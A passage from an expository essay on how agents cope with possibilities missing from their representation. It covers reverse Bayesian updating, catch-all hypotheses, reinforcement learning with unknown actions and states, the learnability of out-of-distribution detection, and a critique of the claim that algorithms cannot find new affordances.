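The model also allows agents with different vocabularies to deal with each other. In one example, the owner of a firm knows that someone might sue it but has never thought of a certain innovation, while a potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Suppose the firm is otherwise worth 100, and each event has a 50% chance of happening. The lawsuit would lower the firm's value by 20, and the innovation would raise it by 20. The owner then values the firm at 90 and the buyer values it at 110,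 so both are willing to trade at 100. If they had the same vocabulary and the same beliefs, they would have no such reason to trade. Well-known theorems rule out purely speculative trade between rational people who are never certain of anything false, but those theorems assume that everyone has the same list of possibilities.

Such models describe unawareness from the viewpoint of a modeller who already has the full vocabulary. They show that the idea is consistent, but don't explain what the farmer should believe after his neighbour mentions fungus.

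### When a possibility joins the list

Ordinary Bayesian updating only moves probability among possibilities that already have some, so it cannot assign any to a possibility the agent has never considered. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*, under which the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same when an agent becomes aware of a new one.

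Suppose the farmer had thought there was a 50% chance that drought ruined his crop, a 30% chance that it was poor soil and a 20% chance that it was insects. He now gives fungus 20%. The rule scales the others down by a fifth, to 40%, 24% and 16%, so that they remain in the ratio 5:3:2. It does not determine how much fungus should get. If he gave it 60%, the others would fall to 20%, 12% and 8%. The argument for the rule is that the farmer learns nothing from hearing about fungus about whether drought is more likely than poor soil.

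The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson published counterexamples in 2021. In one, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair rather than just being good friends. Then somebody suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party for you, which had not occurred to you. An affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship, although you had considered both from the beginning.

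Some invented numbers show why. Suppose you originally thought there was a 5% chance of an affair and a 95% chance of mere friendship, and that such a secret visit was 50% likely given an affair but only 0.5% likely given friendship. After seeing the visit, your odds are 0.025 to 0.00475, or about 5 to 1, in favour of an affair. Now you realise that if they are just friends, there is a 10% chance that they are planning a party, which would also make a secret visit 50% likely. The probability of the visit given friendship rises to 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0545, and the odds become 0.025 to 0.052, or about 2 to 1 against an affair.

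In their other main example, a filmgoer wonders whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, and whether the film is in French or German. She then realises that the difficulty of the language will also matter to her. She expects easy language because she knows that the cinema's owner has simple tastes. She associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely to her than before.

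In both cases the new possibility changes the significance of something the person already knew. One could therefore keep the rule but apply it to the probabilities from before the evidence, and then update on that evidence again. With the numbers above, this gives the right answer, because the original ratio of 5 to 95 never changes. But this requires the agent to remember its evidence, which it may not be able to separate from its starting beliefs.

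Some learning algorithms do not keep that evidence. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that learns which variables influence which others. When it discovers a new variable, it gives a share ρ of its belief (10% in the experiments) to explanations that include the variable and multiplies its belief in each old explanation by 1 − ρ, which keeps their ratios the same. It then discards its old data. If the new variable changes what those data meant, as in the story of the party, the agent can correct its beliefs only with new data.

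### "Something else"

An agent can also prepare for possibilities it has not thought of. The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that scientists should reserve some probability for a *catch-all hypothesis*, the hypothesis that none of the theories they are considering is true. This does not conflict with KU introspection, because an agent can know that it is missing something without knowing what.

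The farmer might give drought 45%, poor soil 27%, insects 18% and "something else" 10%. When his neighbour mentions fungus, he can move 6 of those last 10 percentage points to it and keep the first three probabilities the same. But if he keeps hearing new explanations, the reserve eventually runs out, and he has to take probability from the earlier ones.

The main problem is that "something else" makes no definite predictions. Suppose the farmer finds orange spots on the leaves, which have a probability of 1% given drought or poor soil and 2% given insects. If q is their probability given the catch-all, then after seeing them he should give the catch-all a probability of

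0.1q / (0.0108 + 0.1q).

This can range from zero, if q is 0, to about 90%, if q is 1, and the hypothesis does not specify q. He can still compare the named causes with each other, since q does not affect the ratios between their probabilities. But he cannot work out how seriously to take the possibility that they are all wrong, or whether an expensive treatment would be worthwhile if they are. A cautious decision rule may help him choose without knowing q.

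A catch-all category that makes definite predictions can be worse. Uber's software had a catch-all class for "other" objects and predicted that everything in it would stand still.

Deciding how much probability to reserve is also hard. When an agent samples repeatedly from a stable source, statisticians can estimate the chance that the next item will be of a new kind. Scientific theories do not arrive this way, so the best evidence may come from history. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence they had supported those theories just as well as the ones they held. For example, Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds particles that collect in the reproductive cells and pass on its traits. According to Stanford, Darwin did not consider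 that parents and children might resemble each other because both grew from the same hereditary material, although this would have explained much of the same evidence.

Stanford concludes that current scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too. This matters most when they support a theory by eliminating its rivals, because they can only eliminate rivals that somebody has thought of.

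The argument suggests that giving the catch-all a very small probability is overconfident for fundamental theories, but it does not establish what the probability should be. Stanford's cases come from theories that lost, and counting only those overstates how often theorists miss the right answer. Far more people are also looking for alternatives now than in Darwin's time. And a missing theory does not always matter in practice. Nobody in 1800 had thought of relativity, but Newton's mechanics was accurate enough for any machine engineers could build then.

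### Agents that look for new actions

In reinforcement learning, researchers usually model an agent's situation as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). The agent takes an action in some state, receives a reward, and moves to another state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent may have to learn the probabilities and rewards, but it normally knows all its actions from the start. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) drops this assumption. Its agent knows only some of its actions, but has an *explore* action that sometimes reveals another one. The agent has no reason to explore if it does not suspect that anything is missing.

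Whether such an agent can learn to act nearly as well as possible depends on D(t), the chance that its t-th attempt to explore succeeds after all earlier ones have failed. Suppose one valuable action is missing and D(t) = 1/(t+1)². The chance that the agent has still not found it after t attempts is

(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²) … (1 − 1/(t+1)²) = (t+2) / (2(t+1)).

An agent may know that an action exists and exactly how much it is worth but still not find it, like a mathematician who knows how valuable a proof would be but cannot find one. Suppose that attempt t finds the action with probability D(t) = 1/(t+1)² if all earlier attempts have failed. The chance that the agent has still not found the action is then 75% after one attempt, 54.5% after ten and 50.5% after a hundred. It never falls below 50%, so an agent that explores forever has only a 50% chance of success. If D(t) = 1/(t+1) instead,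 the chance of failure after t attempts is 1/(t+1), which is below 1% after a hundred attempts and keeps falling.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the sum of D(t) over all t generally determines whether an algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm URMAX can, even without being given the number of missing actions. The time URMAX takes depends on how quickly the sum grows. If the sum grows like log t, as in the second example, the time is polynomial in 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. If it grows only like log log t, the time is exponential in 1/δ.

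But URMAX requires D(t) to be known, and an agent that is missing an action may have little idea how hard that action is to find. Halpern and colleagues point out that the condition holds when the agent tries random combinations from a finite set, such as the possible settings of a helicopter's controls. The chance of success is then the same on every attempt. However, such an agent can already describe every candidate and only has to find out which ones are useful. The farmer could not have found fungicide by trying new combinations of seed and fertiliser.

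### Learning from an expert

Innes and Lascarides therefore give their agent an expert to talk to. If the agent has been doing badly, the expert may name an action that would have been better in the last step. This can be an action the agent did not know about.

Contradictory advice can reveal a missing variable. Suppose an expert tells a robot to fetch an umbrella one day and to go straight out the next, although both situations look identical to the robot. If the expert is right both times, the situations must differ in a way that the robot's variables don't capture. The robot asks which variable was different, and the expert answers "rain". The robot also asks for a missing variable if no reward function built from the variables it knows fits all the rewards it has received.

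Innes and Lascarides tested this on two problems. In the smaller one, a robot has to buy and deliver coffee, and starts out knowing about only one of its four actions and one of the six relevant variables. The larger one is a factory with 14 actions, 14 variables and 774,144 combinations of state and action. In both, the agent learned to behave nearly optimally, and did so faster than a version that started from scratch after every discovery. Keeping the old ratios therefore helped on these problems, despite Steele and Stefánsson's objection. With a more tolerant expert, the coffee robot was never told about the umbrella, because it was already doing well enough without one.

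The method works because the expert has the complete vocabulary, never makes a mistake and always cooperates. It moves the problem from the agent to its adviser, so it helps only if somebody has already thought of the missing factor.

### Discovering new states

In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that knows all its actions but not all the states they can lead to. They describe their model as the first mathematical one of unknown unknowns in reinforcement learning, although Halpern and colleagues published theirs fifteen years earlier. Halpern and colleagues thought missing states were the easier problem, because an agent that knows its actions can use standard methods to learn what they do in a new state.

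When the agent reaches an unknown state, it first assumes that the state is worth the average of the states it knows. If those are worth 10, 6 and 2, the new one starts at 6. The agent does the same for each action's value, then adjusts these estimates as it learns. Its regret, the total reward it loses compared with an agent that behaves optimally from the start, is at most of order

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T,

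ignoring constants and logarithms. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and T the number of episodes. For large T, the bound grows like √T, so the average loss per episode falls towards zero.

The last term is the only one that does not appear in the bound for the underlying algorithm, which knows every state from the start. Zhu and colleagues say their bound matches the best existing ones, but it does so only when there are at least H × S actions. With 10 steps, 200 states and 5 actions, the last term is 20 times as large as the first.

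The guarantee also assumes that, with high probability, no undiscovered state is worth more than the average known one. The algorithm needs a safe upper estimate of what an undiscovered state is worth, and this assumption lets it use the average. But the assumption excludes worlds where the best options are likely to be among those the agent has not found.

Another assumption is that every action can lead from any state to any other with a certain minimum probability. For 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and δ = 0.05, that minimum is about 0.41%, so there can be at most 244 states. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agent will probably discover every state within √T episodes, which is 100 here. However, their bound applies to one state at a time. If there were 244 states and each was equally likely at every step, the agent would still be missing about four, on average, after 100 episodes.

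The model also assumes that the agent can tell when it has reached a new state. The memoryless agent in the coin example would never find a new state to add, because a toss that follows heads looks the same to it as one that follows tails.

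## Can an agent detect what it cannot represent?

An agent may be able to tell that its model is wrong without having a better one. The memoryless agent's average loss on the alternating coin is exactly what it expects, so the average doesn't reveal the error, but a count of *runs* (unbroken stretches of the same result) does. Fifty heads and fifty tails in random order form 51 runs on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The alternating coin produces 100 runs in 100 tosses, nearly ten standard deviations too many.

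This test needs no rival hypothesis, because the belief that the tosses are independent already implies how many runs to expect, and a large departure from that number counts against it. Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another, so many Bayesian statisticians go outside the rule and also compare their data with data simulated from the fitted model.

A fair coin gives every sequence of 100 tosses the same probability, 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so improbability alone can't show that a sequence is suspicious. Someone has to think of a statistic, a number computed from the data, that separates suspicious sequences from ordinary ones, and every statistic misses something. One such statistic is the number of runs, or unbroken stretches of the same result. A coin that keeps repeating two heads then two tails produces 50 runs in 100 tosses, almost exactly the number expected from a fair coin. Comparing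 each toss with the one two places earlier exposes this pattern, because the two never match. But that check misses the repeating cycle TTTHTHHH, which contains every sequence of three tosses equally often. Similar cycles exist for blocks of any length, and a good pseudorandom generator passes every test that anyone could realistically run.

Choosing a statistic therefore also means choosing a representation. Counting runs, for example, requires the one bit of memory that the agent lacks. A separate monitor can still be useful, because it only has to compute a number, while a richer model has more parameters to estimate. The agent could also have monitored its winnings, but they would have revealed the problem only after it had lost money.

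Running many tests produces false alarms. If a thousand tests each have a 1% chance of a false alarm, about ten will flag a good model. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test, and a pattern as strong as the alternating coin would still easily be detected. A fair coin produces 100 runs in 100 tosses with a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, which would be convincing even among a billion billion tests.

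### Estimating how much is missing

An agent can sometimes estimate how often it will meet something new. Suppose a company that tests self-driving cars has logged 1,000 objects on the road, and 40 of them are of kinds that appear only once in the log. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next object is of a new kind is 40/1,000, or 4%. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

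This works because an object in the log would have been new to an observer who had met only the other 999 if and only if its kind appears once in the log. That is true of 40 of the 1,000 objects, so an observer who has met about 1,000 objects finds roughly 4% of further objects new.

An agent could reserve this 4% for a catch-all hypothesis, but it would not know what the unseen kinds are, or even how many there are. A hundred kinds with a probability of 0.04% each would fit the log, and so would a million far rarer ones.

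The estimate also assumes that future objects come from the same source as past ones. If the company moves its cars from Arizona to northern Norway, the log contains no information about how often they will meet reindeer. An opponent is a worse problem, because it can choose what the agent meets. Before the cyclic adversary appeared, an estimate based on KataGo's practice games would have made circular groups seem a minor concern.

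Finally, the count depends on the agent's categories. The memoryless agent distinguishes two kinds of toss and has observed both many times, so its estimate is zero. Software that assigns every unfamiliar object to one class called "other" will also soon stop finding anything new.

### When is novelty learnable?

Machine-learning researchers study a more ambitious task, *out-of-distribution detection*, in which a learner that has met only familiar inputs must flag novel ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, state it formally. The learner receives labelled samples from a familiar distribution. Afterwards, a share α of its inputs comes from a novel distribution, which it has never sampled. It has to label the familiar inputs correctly and flag the rest. The risk of a detector h is

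R_α(h) = (1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h),

where R_in is its average loss on familiar inputs and R_out its average loss on novel ones. Detection is learnable for a given set of possible worlds, each a pair of familiar and novel distributions, if some algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest in its hypothesis class as the familiar samples accumulate, at a rate that holds in every one of those worlds.

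The learner knows neither α nor the novel distribution. Fang and colleagues prove that it can succeed only if, for every α from 0 up to but not including 1,

min R_α(h) = (1 − α)·min R_in(h) + α·min R_out(h),

where each minimum is over all detectors in the class (strictly, the lowest value they can approach). In other words, the best compromise must cost nothing. There must be detectors that come as close as one likes to the best possible result on familiar inputs and on novel inputs at the same time.

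Overlap between the two kinds of input can break this condition. Suppose a sorting machine has met only chanterelles, 20% of which are pale, and a poisonous look-alike is always pale. Accepting pale mushrooms lets every look-alike through, for a risk of α, while rejecting them wastes a fifth of the chanterelles, for a risk of 0.2(1 − α). Accepting is better only when fewer than one mushroom in six is a look-alike, so the machine cannot learn which policy to choose from chanterelles alone, however many it examines. Both minimums on the right-hand side are zero, because accepting everything wastes no chanterelles and rejecting everything admits no look-alikes, but no single policy achieves both.

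Because of such overlaps, no hypothesis class makes detection learnable over the set of all possible worlds unless all its detectors classify the same inputs as novel. Fang and colleagues also prove that ruling out overlap is not enough to make detection learnable for most classes with a finite *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class can divide into two groups in every possible way. Ordinary learning normally works when it is finite, as it generally is for neural networks of a fixed size. But such a class does not contain every border that might separate the familiar from the novel.

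Detection is learnable under stronger assumptions, for example that only finitely many inputs are possible, that familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, and that the hypothesis class can draw nearly any border between them. A learner can then accept exactly the inputs it has already seen and flag everything else. It never misses a novel input, and its false-alarm rate is the total probability of the familiar inputs it has not yet seen, which the Good–Turing estimate measures. With m possible inputs and n samples, this rate is at most m/(2.718n) on average, so for a thousand possible inputs, 37,000 samples are enough to bring the average down to 1%. Digital images also satisfy the first assumption, but there are about 10²⁹⁵⁹² possible colour pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, which is far too many to memorise.

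Detection is also learnable if the inputs are bounded, there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, and for each of these a single detector is nearly optimal against every novel distribution that might accompany it. It is learnable too if the class of detectors has limited complexity and contains a perfect detector, and familiar and novel inputs together cover the whole space fairly evenly. A region with no familiar samples is then probably novel.

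### A gap too narrow to notice

These results left open whether a richer class, or a learner that can take more samples, could succeed whenever familiar and novel inputs do not overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that neither is enough. They call detection *uniformly learnable* if a learner can reach a given accuracy in every possible world with a number of samples fixed in advance. It is *non-uniformly learnable* if the learner can reach that accuracy by choosing when to stop sampling, provided it always stops eventually.

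Their proof starts with a world where familiar inputs fall evenly between 0 and 1, and a learner that almost always stops within M samples. In a second world, familiar inputs never fall in a gap far narrower than 1/M, and all the novel inputs fall on one point inside that gap. The learner almost certainly receives the same samples in both worlds, so it reaches the same conclusions. To do well in the second world, it must usually reject the point in the gap. But the gap could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the learner must usually reject every point in that interval, which means rejecting the familiar inputs in the first world. The same argument works for a learner that takes more samples if the gap is narrower.

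For any learner, there is therefore some world in which its expected risk is at least α(1 − α). If 10% of inputs are novel, this minimum is 9%, only slightly below the 10% risk of a detector that never flags anything. The result holds for every hypothesis class. It also refutes an earlier conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the class permits ordinary learning and contains a detector that does well on both familiar and novel inputs in each possible world.

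Garov and Chaudhuri then work out which further assumptions help.

| What the learner can assume | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between familiar and novel inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the density of one kind of input changes gradually, within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
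| No overlap, and a convex familiar region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) | Only in one dimension | Only in one dimension |
| The same, with a continuous distribution of familiar inputs | Yes | Only in one dimension |

If the learner knows the minimum distance between familiar and novel inputs, it can accept everything within that distance of a sample without ever accepting a novel input. Its false alarms become rarer as the samples fill the familiar region. If the size of the region is unknown, the learner first has to estimate it. For a target risk of 2%, it can draw 369 samples and measure how far the farthest lies from the first. With a probability of at least 97.5%, a ball of that radius around the first sample contains 99% of the familiar distribution. The learner can then use the radius to calculate how many more samples it needs to fill the ball.

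The number of samples required can be enormous. The proof divides the space around the first sample into small cubes and requires enough samples to reach every cube that holds a significant share of the familiar inputs. If the familiar region is at most ten times as wide as the minimum distance, the bound on the number of cubes is 800 in two dimensions but about 10¹⁸ in ten.

Practical detectors still often work reasonably well. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest this may be because real data have convenient properties and are not the worst case. That is plausible when a camera photographs an unfamiliar animal, but less so when an opponent is searching for inputs the detector misses.

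### What a network's features leave out

Because images have thousands of dimensions, most detectors use the features a neural network computes, or the network's confidence in its answer, instead of comparing images pixel by pixel. These detectors can respond only to differences that the features preserve.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. A standard detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random novel image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5.

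Li and colleagues estimated how much error no detector could remove by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, although a real detector has no novel images to train on. On a difficult benchmark, the classifier still misranked more than 5% of pairs, even with features from the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, but a more flexible classifier might have found differences that the linear one missed.

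Even when the features preserve a difference, the detector has to weight the right features. Using only the most informative directions in the feature space improved the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. However, Li and colleagues needed the novel images to find those directions, and the directions that helped with one set of images could hurt with another. They also trained a network with a class for anything unfamiliar, using cups and skyscrapers as examples. It classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters, which were more like the porcupines it was trained to recognise.

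A better model of the familiar data does not solve this problem. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, familiar and novel readings are normally distributed around 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that knows the familiar distribution exactly has no information about which side the novel readings will come from, so it treats very low and very high readings as equally strange. It ranks a novel reading as stranger than a familiar one 85.5% of the time. A detector that wrongly places the familiar readings far below 0 treats only high readings as strange, and it ranks the pair correctly 92.1% of the time.

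Uncertainty about which hypothesis is true is not a reliable warning sign either, because it usually shrinks as the agent sees more familiar data, even if every hypothesis is false. When Li and colleagues gave a three-class classifier more training data, a detector that relied partly on this uncertainty got worse.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, measured how training changes what a detector can find. They took eleven image collections, each from a single domain, such as slides of colon tissue, satellite photographs or pictures of food. In each collection, they held back a third of the classes and trained networks to classify the rest. The novel images came from the held-back classes or from other domains, including handwritten digits, house numbers and chest X-rays. One detector compared each image's features with those of its nearest neighbours in the training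 set. They applied it to the features of DINOv2, a network already trained on a wide variety of images, before and after further training on the single domain.

The table shows the percentage of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the novel ones, averaged over ten of the collections. Random guessing would wrongly flag 95% of the familiar images.

| Features | Novel images from other domains | Novel images from held-back classes |
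|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 before training on the domain | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| DINOv2 after training on the domain | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| Both, one after the other | 3.2% | 65.2% |

Training on the domain made the detector somewhat better at detecting new classes within it and much worse at detecting images from outside it. If every training image is a tissue slide, the features that mark it as a slide do not help to classify it. Yang and colleagues prove that a network that keeps only the information needed to predict its labels will discard these features. Real networks evidently keep some of them, since 25.4% is far better than guessing. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment cannot distinguish information the network has lost from information the detector uses badly.

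The loss can still cause strange failures. One detector relied on the confidence of a different network, also trained on colon tissue. To catch 95% of handwritten digits, it had to flag 38.2% of the tissue slides. The nearest-neighbour detector with the original DINOv2 features flagged almost none of the slides. (The paper's abstract gives 53% instead of 38.2% for digits, but 53% is the average over eight sets of novel images.)

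DINOv2 could compute the missing features before the extra training, so the network's blind spot is learned. But a detector that receives only the final features cannot express the problem. If two images have the same features, the detector must give them the same score, whatever threshold or distance it uses.

Training without labels can discard the opposite kind of information. In an earlier paper, *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) trained a network to recognise when two altered copies of a photograph, such as different crops or colours, came from the same original. They used photographs of faces with seven expressions and held some expressions back from training. A network can match two copies of a face without encoding its expression, and a nearest-neighbour detector that used this network's features had an AUROC of only 0.520 on the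 new expressions, compared with 0.708 for a detector based on a network trained with labels.

They also tested detectors based on a model trained on captioned pictures. The best of these had an AUROC of 0.811 on new kinds of car and 0.849 on new dishes, but none did better than 0.587 on new expressions. The captions often gave a car's make and model, but some pictures captioned as angry showed only a fist and no face.

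## Can an agent enlarge its own representation?

In most of the cases so far, somebody else supplied the possibility missing from the agent's representation. Programmers changed Interactive Brokers' software so it could show negative prices, and a neighbour told the barley farmer about fungus. The first agent to meet a new problem has nobody to ask, so it would have to extend its representation by itself.

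Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that every living thing can enlarge its own representation to some degree and that no algorithm can. By an algorithm they mean any process that can run on a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Their argument therefore covers every program that runs on an ordinary computer, including neural networks and the software that controls robots.

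### The engine block and the coconut

The argument relies on *affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an agent, for good or ill. A step affords climbing, while a locked door is an obstacle. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. *General intelligence needs new affordances.* An intelligent agent has to improvise, like somebody who stops a leak in the ceiling with a cork, a wax-soaked rag and some duct tape.
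2. *Nobody can list the uses of an object in advance.* An engine block drives a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack, and its corners can crack coconuts. None of these uses follows logically from another.
3. *An algorithm works only within what is predefined.* It starts with fixed kinds of objects, properties and operations, and it can only combine them.
4. *Therefore no algorithm can be generally intelligent*, because none can find a truly new use for anything.

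Roli and colleagues compare an algorithm's possibilities to LEGO bricks. The number of possible constructions is huge, but the ways bricks fit together are fixed. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter can join the bricks in ways that LEGO's rules do not cover.

They also imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot may discover that the block is hard and has sharp corners, but it cannot tell that these properties matter and the block's position does not. They concede that a planning program could find the solution if it knew the block's properties, that hard, sharp corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. But they say the use would then already be implicit in the program, and so not new.

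They think some things are good or bad for an organism because it constantly rebuilds and maintains itself, whereas nothing is relevant to an algorithm because it has no wants.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, develop this last point using the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between a *small world*, where every problem is well defined, and a *large world*, where clues are scarce and ambiguous and unfamiliar situations keep arising. They hold that algorithms exist only in small worlds. An organism lives in a large world, and before it can reason about a problem it has to form a small one by working out what is relevant. They argue that it does this by setting competing strategies against one another, and that no algorithm can fully capture the process because its parts continually help to create each other.

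### Their answers to four objections

Roli and colleagues argue that when a deep-learning system seems to discover new categories, those categories are already implicit in its designers' choices. The system finds patterns that nobody pointed out to it, but the designers chose the algorithm, the training set-up and the function that it maximises. Without such guidance, a learner would have no basis for selecting one pattern over another.

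Programs also surprise the people who write them. Roli and colleagues reply that a surprising chess move still follows from the program, and that observers fail to predict it only because they lack information or computing power. They are right, but this means surprise is not evidence for either side.

A third objection is that future technology may overcome the problem. They accept this because their claim covers only machines equivalent to a Turing machine. They mention robots made from living cells as one possibility.

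The objection they call quite serious is that an algorithm might imitate an organism so well that no experiment could tell the two apart. They reply that their theory would still explain organisms better, because it accounts for self-repair as well as goals. That may be so, but a perfect imitation would also open the coconut, so we can find out whether a machine can solve problems its designers did not foresee without settling whether its resourcefulness is genuine.

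### A list or a language

The first premise is reasonable, and so is the second, since nobody could write down every use of an engine block. But an agent does not need such a list. A few lines of code can produce any whole number, even though no list contains them all. Similarly, a general-purpose programming language can express every rule that a computer could follow. An agent that writes and tests programs in such a language has all of those rules in its hypothesis class, although its designers listed none of them.

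The block can hold down paper and crack coconuts because of its weight, shape and hardness, though the second use does not follow from the first. A physics simulator with measurements of the block and the coconut could try different heights and angles and find that the shell breaks, even if nobody who wrote the simulator had thought of coconuts.

Roli and colleagues would call this recombination. But every written description of an invention is a recombination of letters, including their own description of the cork and the rag. If recombination never counts as novelty, no invention that somebody can describe in writing is new. If it sometimes counts, the third premise does not rule out algorithms.

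The problem with the argument is that "predefined" is ambiguous. It could mean that the designers listed a possibility, or only that the possibility follows from the program and the data it receives. Every algorithm is limited to what is predefined in the second sense. But an algorithm is unable to find unlisted uses only if it is limited to what its designers listed, and a program that generates its own descriptions is not. A robot's data also come from the world, so its designers need not have anticipated them.

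Roli and colleagues' empirical evidence comes from artificial life, a field that tries to evolve digital organisms. In simulations such as Avida, these organisms became predators and parasites, but their evolution always stalled at some level of complexity, so those simulations lacked something. Roli and colleagues believe it was the ability of living things to maintain themselves and act on their own goals, but it could have just been a richer environment.

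They would probably reply that producing a description is not the same as understanding it. A program that prints every English sentence will eventually print one about cracking coconuts on an engine block, but it will also print an astronomical number of useless ones, and it has no way to tell which matters.

An agent can handle this difficulty if it has a goal and can test its ideas. Remembering the last toss was relevant to the coin-tossing agent because it cut the agent's total log-loss from 71.4 to 8.5. The robot also has a goal, which Roli and colleagues gave it. Perhaps only something like an organism can have goals that nobody gave it, but the robot does not need such goals to open a coconut.

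The robot's task is hardest when it gets no sign of progress until the end. Suppose the task takes five steps in the right order, with 100 possible actions at each step. A random sequence of actions has a 1 in 10¹⁰ chance of succeeding. If the robot can recognise each correct step when it takes it, it needs about 500 trials on average. Working backwards from the goal can provide these signs of progress. For example, a shell breaks under concentrated force, and a hard corner concentrates force, so the robot should look for a hard corner.

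The same arithmetic applies to organisms. Roli and colleagues think that even bacteria can exploit new opportunities to some extent, and that natural selection then preserves the useful behaviour. But bacteria acquire many new abilities through random mutation, which a program can imitate. It seems inconsistent to call this discovery in bacteria but dismiss the robot's random search as "blind luck".

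### In principle, within a budget and in time

The reply about languages shows only that an agent can express every computable rule in principle. To use a rule, the agent also needs enough memory to hold it and enough computing power to run it, and it has to find the rule in time for the decision that depends on it.

An agent that can represent a solution may still be unable to find it. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a search method that runs all possible programs side by side and gives each program of ℓ bits roughly 2^−ℓ of the computing time. If the agent can check whether an answer is correct, this search finds a solution in about 2^ℓ times as long as the right program needs to run. For a program of 100 bits, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ times as long, which is far too long to be practical even if the program runs in a second.

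Now suppose the agent invents some terms that let it write the same program in 40 bits. The factor drops to about 1.1 × 10¹². The new terms shorten the description, which makes the search about 10¹⁸ times faster, but they do not let the agent state anything it could not state before. Finding good terms also takes time, so this is worthwhile mainly when the agent can use them for many problems.

"Enlarging a representation" can therefore mean gaining expressive power or gaining better vocabulary. The memoryless agent needed the power to express a pattern, which it could not have gained by rearranging its existing hypotheses. An agent with a general-purpose language already has that power and mostly needs better vocabulary. A transformer that cannot complete a long computation in one pass can still write a program that does.

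Some solutions would stay out of reach even in principle if organisms did things that no computer can calculate. Roli and colleagues infer that they do from the impossibility of listing affordances, but this does not follow. Jaeger and colleagues add, correctly, that simulating a process is different from showing that the process is a computation. But a plan for opening a coconut devised by a simulated inventor would still work on a real coconut.

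### Is mathematical insight an algorithm?

Roli and colleagues argue that even mathematical discovery is not algorithmic. They cite Andrew Wiles, who compared his search for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around a series of dark rooms until he found the light switch in each. In their view, every such moment of insight is an act of making meaning, which no algorithm can perform.

An algorithm can in principle find any proof that exists in a given formal system by listing all possible proofs in order of length and checking each one. This would take impractically long for any interesting theorem, so the claim about insight has to be about what an algorithm can find in a practical amount of time.

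Given time, AI systems found proofs of famous conjectures in 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, posed in the 1970s. The conjecture states that if no single link in a network is the only connection between two parts, the network has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces use each of the twelve edges twice. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) also mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude. The cycle double cover proof is clearer evidence, because Alpöge may have contributed some of the insight behind the other proof.

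A neural network on a digital computer is an algorithm in Roli and colleagues' sense. So either an algorithm can have mathematical insight, or a famous conjecture can be settled without it. They could reply that these problems are small worlds because mathematicians had already stated them precisely. But Fermat's Last Theorem, their own example of what algorithms cannot do, was also stated precisely. Deciding which questions to ask, or inventing a new branch of mathematics, may be harder to automate.

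### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark, released in March 2026, that tests whether an agent can make sense of a world nobody has described to it. In each game, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The prompt contains an instruction to win, but not the rules or what counts as winning. The designers also wanted every game to be new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs.

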